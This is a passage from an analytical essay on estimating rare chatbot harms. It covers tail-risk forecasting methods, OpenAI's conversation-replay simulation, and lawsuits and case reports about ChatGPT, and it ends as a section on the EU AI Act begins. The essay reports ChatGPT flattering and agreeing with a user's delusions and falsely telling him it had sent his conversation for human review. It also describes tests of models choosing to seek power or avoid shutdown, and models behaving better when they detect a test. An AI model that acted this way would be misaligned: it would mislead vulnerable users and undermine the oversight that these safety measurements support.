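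In a made-up example, the riskiest 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| How rare the prompt is | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
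| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |

The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type. They give a plausible argument and experimental evidence for this assumption, but no proof.

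Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also suggests how a forecast could fail. In many lakes the temperature drops abruptly at a certain layer, which can't be predicted from measurements taken above it. Likewise, results from ten prompts in a small test may be of little use for predicting how a model responds to a kind of prompt that the test didn't contain.

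### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological subjects. A model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts on each subject. The researchers calculated how likely several Claude models were to answer with a particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of worst-query forecasts were that close.

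The average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some of the other forecasts must have been very inaccurate. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even an error that large can be small in absolute terms. The average absolute error was below two percentage points.

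The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

A model can express the same harmful instructions in many ways, so the probability of one exact sentence is a crude measure. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a telltale keyword. The typical forecast for the worst query was off by a factor of only about 1.5.

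In these experiments, the deployment was at most about 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line across six powers of ten, twice as far as anyone had checked.

### When future prompts differ from the test

The forecasts assume that test prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Either would break the assumption for the service as a whole.

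The forecast can understate the risk to a vulnerable user even if the service's traffic never changes, because her messages may come from the dangerous end of the distribution. Suppose the forecast in the table is right, so the riskiest prompt in 100,000 has a 1 in 60 chance of a harmful reply. Someone who sends 1,000 typical messages has about a 1% chance of ever sending a prompt that risky. A person in crisis might send ten such prompts in one night, which would give her about a 15% chance of at least one harmful reply.

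Companies face a similar problem with system prompts. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's average error in forecasting the highest probability of a bad answer was within five percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. It rose to 14 points when no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%.

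A developer could learn from such a forecast that one customer in 50,000 will probably have a system prompt that makes the model misbehave, but not which customer. A company can get a more useful answer by running the model with its own system prompt and sampling many replies to the same questions, though a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in practice.

The company could also apply the whole method to its own traffic. Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries or a small beta test as the evaluation set. The forecast would then cover that company's mix of users, as long as the mix stayed the same.

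### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in June 2026, uses real conversations instead of test prompts. It cuts off a past conversation after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the same graders measure the real rate.

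The study by Williams and colleagues used 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 after its release and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000. A few errors were far larger, including the 21-fold miss described earlier.

The simulation predicted changes much better than hard test prompts did. In 13 cases, the real rate of some prohibited content changed by at least half. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them. The hard prompts, which are the kind OpenAI reports in system cards, did so in seven, about as many as expected by chance.

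The simulation did less well against the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than reusing the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, and it had no overall advantage. Rates changed substantially in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of those, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

The results were worse in the three categories that matter most to vulnerable users. The table shows bad replies per 100,000.

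| | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe replies about self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

In all three, the old rate was closer to the actual rate than the forecast was. Chance could explain the self-harm result, because 5 per 100,000 in a sample of 200,000 is only about ten replies, but it can't plausibly explain why the forecast for emotional reliance was off by a factor of three.

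Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how web searches behave. They found this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and comparing the results with its original replies. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

The simulation replaces only one reply, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. Better engineering won't remove this limitation. A new model that encouraged dependence from the first message might have led the user into a quite different conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were of average rates, not of what happens to one person over months.

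A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with a user. Replayed conversations have an advantage here because they closely resemble real ones. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5% of both real and replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of those from standard tests.

### Whose conversations the forecast covers

The study used only conversations with the Thinking models in ChatGPT, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding product Codex, OpenAI employees, conversations with file attachments, and Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history. People with a painful secret may be more likely than others to use Temporary Chats or to opt out of having their data used. If so, the sample contains too few of the people at highest risk.

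With Enterprise and API traffic left out, the closest evidence about business use comes from OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI separately replayed about 120,000 of their coding sessions and later simulated more than 54,000 such tasks for GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Astra drew about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. These results cover only coding at OpenAI, where the code, tools and staff differ from those of a bank or a hospital. OpenAI cautions in the Astra system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

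A company could run the same kind of simulation with its own records, and even other people's conversations can help. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 public chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts of ChatGPT's rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT data. A company's own recent conversations should match its future traffic better, but it would have fewer of them. By the rule of three, 50,000 replayed conversations without a failure would put an upper bound of about 1 in 17,000 on the failure rate.

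OpenAI's limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages is also high for catastrophic failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### The chance of harm from one prompt

Other researchers fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's random choice of words produces a harmful reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 313 harmful requests. When the models answered each request once, always choosing the likeliest next word, each gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When they answered each request 10,000 times with randomly sampled words, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

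Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so the study uses importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often. They sample from this version, then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful reply with probability 1 in 10,000, and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each such reply from the unsafe version gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 will be that reply. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability, 0.0001. In contrast, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful reply.

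In the experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy. But it requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most outside tests of ChatGPT or Claude. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the method also needs some harmful replies to begin with, and finding those can itself be a rare-event problem. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building an unsafe version, and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished replies that seem likely to become harmful.

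These estimates are harder to check for rarer failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, where direct sampling is impractical. It reports that a flaw in one existing approach mostly causes it to overestimate the probability of rare events, and proposes better rules for scoring such estimates.

An accurate estimate for one prompt may also be little help in predicting the risk from another. When another model reworded 309 of the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, the chance of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, a rewording raised the model Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply from less than one in a million to 19%. Two users who ask for the same thing in different words can therefore face very different risks.

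The study also used estimates for some prompts to forecast the worst case among others, and the forecasts were close. But the test was easy because the study split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so nearly every request had versions in both halves. A new user may make a request that appears in neither half.

### Searching artificial prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) varies the prompt instead. Its method, RareTrap, needs only the model's replies, so it works on commercial models. RareTrap generates artificial prompts by a fixed random rule and estimates the share that produce an extreme response. The study measured extremely long or repetitive replies, which waste computing power. It did not measure harm to users.

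RareTrap estimates the probability of rare events in stages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a tenth of the artificial prompts produced replies of at least 878 tokens. The method then generated new prompts similar to that tenth, and a tenth of the new replies reached 1,719 tokens. At the next stage, a tenth of replies reached 8,118 tokens, and at the last stage about a third reached 20,000. Multiplying these fractions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335) gives a probability of about 1 in 3,000 that one of the original artificial prompts produces a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimate took 3,700 replies. Direct sampling of the same number would have found only about one reply that long.

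The result depends heavily on the rule that generates the prompts. A different rule changed some estimated probabilities by a factor of up to 100. The probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same rule, but Eshra and colleagues say they aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Averages over the worst prompts

A simpler way to expose rare failures is to report a model's average failure rate on its worst prompts. Suppose two models each fail 1% of the time on average. The first fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while the second fails 20% of the time on 5% of prompts and never on the rest. On the worst 5% of prompts, the average failure rate is 1% for the first model and 20% for the second.

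Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, applied this measure to 11 models and 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges scored each reply for bias, unfairness, ethical faults and unreliable claims, and the researchers combined these into one risk score. Here are six of the models:

| | Average score | Average over the worst 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
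| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

According to the paper's abstract, models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their tails, but the published scores don't support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have nearly equal averages, and their worst-prompt scores differ by only 8%. For DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large, the difference is 4%. On these prompts, the average was a good guide to which model had the worse tail.

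The average score was a poor guide to how bad the worst scores were. Each model's score on its worst prompt was about 4 to 11 times its average, and the ratio was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the best average. The choice of prompt explained about 26% of the variation in scores, compared with 14% for the choice of model. Abhishek and colleagues stress that the scores aren't harm rates, so a score of 3.8 can't be converted into a user's chance of injury.

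### Prompts, groups and totals

These methods answer different questions, and few of the answers apply directly to one user or company.

| Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Elicitation probability, including estimates by importance sampling | One prompt with fixed wording and settings |
| Worst-query risk | The riskiest prompt in a large body of traffic, without identifying who sends it |
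| Aggregate risk | The chance of any failure in all that traffic |
| Deployment simulation | The share of all replies in the replayed traffic |
| RareTrap | The share of artificial prompts that produce an extreme response |
| Average over the worst 5% | A model's worst prompts in one test set |

None of them describes a group of users unless the researcher selects prompts from that group. Williams and colleagues take a step in this direction by suggesting that future simulations sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the imbalance. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 involves a user in crisis. If a developer replayed 10,000 such conversations and found 200 bad replies, the harm rate for that group would be 2%. Dividing by 2,000 gives the group's contribution to the overall rate, 1 in 100,000, so the developer could publish both figures from the same test.

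## Case reports and court cases

A harm rate is an average over many people, even when it covers only people in crisis. Case reports and lawsuits start with one person's history. They can show what went wrong, in what order and over how long, but not how often such harm happens.

### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, an entrepreneur in Ontario, Canada, started using ChatGPT in 2023 to draft emails and help with work. His *Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI describes nearly two years of ordinary use. The trouble began in May 2025 with an exchange that lasted almost a month and ran to more than a million words.

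In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed Brooks's ChatGPT transcripts with his permission. ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self showed he couldn't die. It had also urged him to warn government agencies.

Adler then ran safety classifiers on some of the conversations. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released these automated graders in March 2025 to study users' emotional well-being. In one sample of 200 messages, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

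Those percentages need to be compared with the rates for ordinary conversations. Agreeing with someone is usually harmless, and if the classifiers also labelled 80% of ordinary conversations this way, 85% would be a weak warning. Still, tools that could have drawn attention to these messages existed two months before Brooks needed them, and OpenAI had not committed to using them.

The transcripts also contain a failure that a test for delusional content would miss. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT claimed to have sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review, and repeated the claim when he questioned it. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't send conversations for review. Brooks then wrote to the company's support staff, who first responded by explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

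A harm rate covers only the kinds of failure that someone chose to count. Once a case report describes a new kind, developers can add it to their tests, and Adler recommends regularly checking whether chatbots are honest about their own abilities. But Brooks needed both the chatbot and the support desk to work, and no test of a model would have covered the support desk.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by November was discussing music, martial arts and comics with it. They allege that it later encouraged his suicidal thinking and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm content, with the rate rising from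 two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing that November, its lawyers argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Insurance Journal, 2025).

The two accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. Suppose a teenager's messages call for a careful reply 150 times, and a chatbot replies well 145 times and dangerously five times. It has replied well 97% of the time, and its developer can truthfully cite well over 100 good replies. But earlier good replies don't make a later dangerous one safe. OpenAI's figure also can't be converted to a rate without knowing how many messages called for a referral. The 377 flags can't be used as the denominator, because a flagged message isn't the same as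 one that needs a referral.

No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The group includes the Raine and Brooks suits and had grown to 33 cases by December, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter rules of product liability.

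### Failures that depend on each other

One harmful reply can make another more likely. A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so a reply that endorses a false belief becomes part of the input for the next one. The replies also change what the user writes. After a week of being told he is a genius, a man will send messages he wouldn't have sent on the first day.

The way Brooks came out of his delusion fits this explanation. The *New York Times* reported that he described his discoveries to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which estimated a near-zero chance that they were real. Gemini had not seen the earlier conversation, but it is also a different model, so the missing history may not be the only reason it did better.

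A made-up example shows how much dependence between replies matters. Suppose a chatbot's reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful if the previous reply was harmless, but a 90% chance if it was harmful. In the long run, about 0.1% of its replies are harmful. For a user who receives 1,000 replies, the table compares this chatbot with one whose replies each have an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful.

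| | Independent failures | Failures that tend to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, by reply | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 63% | about 10% |
| Chance of 20 or more harmful replies in a row | practically zero | about 1.3% |

Far fewer users of the second chatbot ever receive a harmful reply, but about one in 75 gets many in a row. To distinguish the two chatbots, a developer would have to report how often one harmful reply follows another.

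Danger can also build up over messages that each look harmless. Common Sense Media tested four chatbots in 2025 and found that they missed warning signs spread over a conversation, a failure it called "missed breadcrumbs". It attributed this partly to chatbots processing each message independently. But chatbots normally receive the earlier messages too, so they probably fail to connect the signs.

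Dependence also makes it hard to assign someone to a risk group in advance. Brooks began with work emails and Raine with homework. Another of the 33 suits concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and photo captions and died in April 2026. A developer who judged these users by their first months of messages would probably have put none of them in a high-risk group.

A user's own safe history isn't a much better reference class. If Brooks had received 6,000 harmless replies in his first two years, the rule of three would have put his risk below 1 in 2,000 per reply. But by May 2025 he was writing about very different things, so the bound would no longer have applied.

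### Selected cases and missing denominators

Brooks's story became public because he survived, kept his transcripts and was willing to share them. Such reports leave out people who recovered quietly and people whose families never found their chats. Court cases also omit people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, because they have no reason to sue.

Lawsuits are filtered further, since lawyers prefer cases with good records and serious injuries. The 33 coordinated suits amount to about one per 24 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025. This ratio isn't a harm rate because it omits people who were harmed but didn't sue and includes claims that courts may reject. New suits also aren't always independent evidence. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight American states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 share lawyers,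 and that their complaints contain large identical passages.

With so many users, some suicides will follow troubling chatbot conversations by coincidence. The worldwide suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have used it shortly before they died, and some would have mentioned their distress, given that OpenAI finds signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of users each week. A death after a troubling conversation is a reason to investigate, but the timing alone doesn't show that the conversation caused the death.

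Case reports can sometimes establish a cause when the injury is otherwise very rare. Doctors were able to link the drug thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies largely through clusters of cases, because they otherwise hardly ever saw such defects. Suicide and psychosis are too common, and have too many other causes, for a cluster among chatbot users to be as convincing.

Selection also happens within a single case. A critic or defender could pick a page of alarming or sensible replies from a million words of transcript to suit their argument. Adler's analysis is stronger evidence than a handful of screenshots because he had the complete transcripts.

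### General and specific causation

When people blame a product for an illness, American courts usually separate whether the product can cause that kind of harm (general causation) from whether it did so in the plaintiff's case (specific causation). For example, smoking can cause lung cancer, but a smoker who gets lung cancer might have got it anyway.

The general question in the ChatGPT suits is whether long conversations with such a chatbot can cause or worsen delusions or suicidal behaviour. Researchers can't answer this from a harm rate, because it describes replies rather than what happens to users. They would have to compare outcomes between people with different exposure to the chatbot, and the four-week trial with 981 adults was far too small to do that for suicide.

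OpenAI's argument about Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts concerns specific causation. Those thoughts don't rule out ChatGPT as a cause, since a death can have several causes and under California law the test is generally whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. How much they weaken the case depends on how a chatbot's effect combines with a person's existing risk. If a chatbot adds 0.5 percentage points to everyone's risk, someone who started at 1% would face 1.5%, and the chatbot would account for a third of that. If it instead triples everyone's risk, it would account for two-thirds of the total, whatever the starting risk.

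### The doubling of risk

This reasoning leads to a formula that courts have used for drugs and toxic chemicals. The relative risk, RR, is the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among similar people who weren't. The probability that the exposure caused an exposed person's illness, often called the probability of causation, is then

(RR − 1) / RR

Suppose 10 in 10,000 unexposed people develop an illness, compared with 25 in 10,000 exposed people, so the relative risk is 2.5. Ten of the 25 exposed patients would have fallen ill anyway, and the exposure accounts for the other 15. If nothing distinguishes one patient from another, each has a 15/25, or 60%, chance of being among those 15. The formula gives the same answer, (2.5 − 1)/2.5 = 60%.

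A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. The formula gives exactly 50% when the relative risk is 2, which is why some courts look for a doubling of risk. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's limb defects. A federal appeals court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk, and the families lost. Other courts treat a doubling as a guide but not a requirement, because evidence about the plaintiff can raise or lower the probability.

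The main objection is that an average relative risk may not apply to the plaintiff. Suppose everyone starts with the same risk, and heavy chatbot use multiplies it by ten for 5% of people and has no effect on the rest.

| | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible 5% | 10 | 90% |
| Other 95% | 1 | 0% |
| Average over everyone | 1.45 | 31% |

A court that used the average would reject every claim, including those of susceptible people whose cases were 90% likely to be due to the chatbot. If the average were higher, the court could make the opposite mistake and compensate people whom the chatbot hadn't affected. The Texas Supreme Court partly addressed this in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997) by requiring plaintiffs to show that they resemble the people in the study. Judges still have to decide which resemblances matter, which is the reference class problem.

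The formula can give too low a probability when a product helps some people and harms others. If 20 people in a group would die without a chatbot, and the chatbot saves eight of them but causes the deaths of eight people who would have lived, 20 people still die. The relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, although the chatbot caused 40% of the deaths. This could realistically happen with a chatbot that gives many users good advice in a crisis. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have shown that the result can also be too low when an exposure hastens an illness that would have occurred anyway.

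The families mostly object to how OpenAI designed ChatGPT, so the relevant comparison may be with a more cautious version rather than with no chatbot. Even if a study found that people who use ChatGPT do better than people who don't, a safer design might still have prevented some deaths.

Plaintiffs suing a chatbot company have one advantage over plaintiffs who blame a chemical, because a log records what the chatbot wrote, when, and sometimes how the user acted on it. The log can show, for example, whether a particular delusion first appeared in the user's messages or the chatbot's. With such evidence, a court might find specific causation without a relative risk, though it would still have to consider what else was happening in the person's life.

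### One wrong answer from Air Canada

Cause is much easier to establish when a chatbot gives a customer false information about a price. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't allow such claims after travel and refused to pay.

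In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, because its chatbot had misstated a policy to Moffatt. Air Canada had suggested that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have trusted one part of the website more than another.

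The tribunal considered the one answer Moffatt had relied on, which he had saved in a screenshot, and did not ask how often the chatbot was right. Even if the chatbot were right 99.9% of the time, that would not help a customer who had relied on a wrong answer.

A chatbot's general accuracy can still be relevant. The claim against Air Canada was negligent misrepresentation, which required a finding that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A company with thorough tests and a very low error rate could at least argue that it had been careful. The decision also comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts.

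A company can still use an error rate to estimate its costs. If a chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers a year and one in 50 of them costs a customer C$650, the company could face claims of about C$13,000 a year. Most airlines would accept that cost. The same error rate would be intolerable in a service where one wrong answer in 50 led someone to take a dangerous dose of medicine.

### What OpenAI told parents in Oregon

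Companies' general claims about their products' safety can also mislead the people to whom they matter most. On 17 November 2026, Oregon sued OpenAI under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act, accusing the company of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children. Attorney General Dan Rayfield said that no specific incident in the state prompted the suit (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). OpenAI calls its protections for teenagers industry-leading, and no court has ruled on the allegations (Nair, *Oregon is suing OpenAI over teen safety*, 2026).

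Much of the dispute is about who gets the advertised protection. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* quotes an advertisement from the complaint: "always-on teen safety protections and additional parental controls are built into ChatGPT." But parents receive alerts only after linking their account to their child's, and Oregon objects that this step is optional.

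Suppose 20% of teenagers have accounts linked to a parent's, and alerts work in 80% of crises on those accounts. If crises are equally common on linked and unlinked accounts, alerts tell parents about 16% of all crises. OpenAI could accurately report an 80% success rate for linked accounts, while a parent who had never heard of linking would receive no alerts.

OpenAI's page about ChatGPT for Teens does state the condition, offering notifications to parents "with linked teen accounts" and only in "limited high-risk situations". A court may therefore have to decide whether careful wording on one page corrects a broader impression that parents got elsewhere. In federal cases, when a company aims a claim at a particular group, the US Federal Trade Commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A worried parent may read "always-on" differently from an engineer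 who knows how the alerts work.

The state also relies on Common Sense Media's tests with simulated teenagers. Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work*, breaks down ChatGPT's replies to 201 test prompts that called for outside help.

| Support in the reply | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 94% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 74% |
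| Named a specific kind of professional | 58% |
| Named a crisis hotline | 23% |

These results are only test scores, but a company could use them to claim, without defining "help," that its chatbot directs teenagers to help 94% of the time. A parent who took "help" to mean a crisis hotline would be wrong about most of the replies.

Oregon may be able to win on misrepresentation without proving that ChatGPT injured any particular child, because that claim depends on what OpenAI led parents to believe. Damages are harder to establish. The state wants at least $2.035 billion, a figure Rayfield said his office based on how many children in Oregon use ChatGPT or have access to it. That number includes children who were exposed but not harmed, so the state would need the average cost per exposed child to calculate a loss from it. The average would be the right figure even though it may not match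 any individual family's loss, because the state is claiming for the total.

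## How a safety claim should be scoped

The scope of a safety claim is the users, product settings, dates and attackers for which it is meant to hold. Parents who see an advertisement for "always-on" protection, for example, have to find out which teenagers it covers. Regulators of chemical plants, medicines and self-driving cars already require companies to state scope, each in a different way.

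### Limits for one person and for a disaster

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set one kind of limit for the risk to an individual and another for societal risk, the risk of an accident that kills many people at once.

| | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker: highest tolerable risk | 1 in 1,000 |
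| Death of a member of the public: highest tolerable risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of either: broadly acceptable risk | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One accident that kills 50 or more people: highest tolerable risk | 1 in 5,000 |

HSE treats the figures as guidelines and expects companies to reduce any risk between the tolerable and broadly acceptable levels as far as is reasonably practicable.

A plant can meet the limit on individual risk but exceed the limit on societal risk, or the reverse. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 60 of its 3,000 neighbours. Each neighbour's risk is 1 in 200,000, far below the individual limit for the public, but the chance of the explosion exceeds the societal limit. A leak that threatens only one cottage, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the person who lives there, meets the societal limit but exceeds the individual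 one.

HSE calculates individual risk for a "hypothetical person" in some fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it or someone who lives at a certain spot and follows an assumed daily routine. HSE usually needs several such people to cover all the significant risks from one hazard.

An AI developer could do the same by simulating many months of use by a hypothetical user, such as a depressed 16-year-old who sends a chatbot 100 messages a night for a month. This doesn't solve the reference class problem, but it makes the choice of class explicit, so critics can object to it. It is hard to know which users to invent, though. Living closer to a chemical plant is nearly always more dangerous, but few developers would have picked Allan Brooks, who used ChatGPT for work emails, as their most exposed user.

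HSE's limits also apply to the risk of death, while a harm rate measures how often replies are dangerous. Suppose one in every 1,000 dangerous replies to people in crisis led to a death. A limit of 1 death per 10,000 people a year would then allow each person in crisis an average of one dangerous reply every ten years. Nobody knows the real figure, so a developer can't yet convert a harm rate into a risk of death.

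A very large service could stay within both of HSE's limits and still have a serious problem. If a chatbot gave each of a billion users a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, about 1,000 would die annually. The risk to each user would be broadly acceptable by HSE's standard, and the societal limit wouldn't apply because the deaths would happen one at a time. A developer with that many users would therefore also need to state the expected total number of deaths.

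AI companies' frameworks for severe risks mostly resemble the societal limit. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework covers "catastrophic" risks as defined in California's frontier AI law and "systemic" risks as defined in the EU's. The Californian definition requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This scope is clear, but one user's suicide falls outside the Californian definition.

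### Drug labels and driving conditions

An American drug label lists the approved use, the patients who must not take the drug (the contraindications) and what is known about particular groups, such as children, pregnant women and people over 65. If evidence for children is missing, the label must include a disclosure, usually the sentence "Safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established."

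Antidepressant labels show why the groups matter. They carry a prominent warning based on trials that compared the drugs with a placebo. The table gives the difference between drug and placebo in the number of patients with suicidal thoughts or behaviour per 1,000 treated.

| Age | Difference from placebo |
|---|---|
| Under 18 | 14 more |
| 18 to 24 | 5 more |
| 25 to 64 | 1 fewer |
| 65 and over | 6 fewer |

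If the four patient groups were the same size, the average would be three more per 1,000, which is wrong for every group and has the wrong sign for two of them.

Self-driving cars have a stated "operational design domain", the conditions in which the system is meant to drive. In June 2023, for example, California allowed Mercedes-Benz to offer its Drive Pilot system on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. The permit excluded city streets, construction zones, heavy rain and heavy fog.

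The evidence for a safety claim has to come from the conditions the claim covers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that crash counts don't measure risk without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than that. If all those miles were on sunny highways, they would provide little evidence about safety on city streets in snow.

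Safety claims for cars and medicines also come with ways to enforce their scope. A car can check its speed and location and keep automated driving off when either is out of scope. Prescribing a drug for an unapproved use is at least a decision made by someone with medical training. A chatbot usually can't tell whether a new user is 15 or in crisis. If a developer knows that many teenagers use its adult product, excluding them from the safety claim makes the claim accurate but doesn't protect them.

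### The EU AI Act

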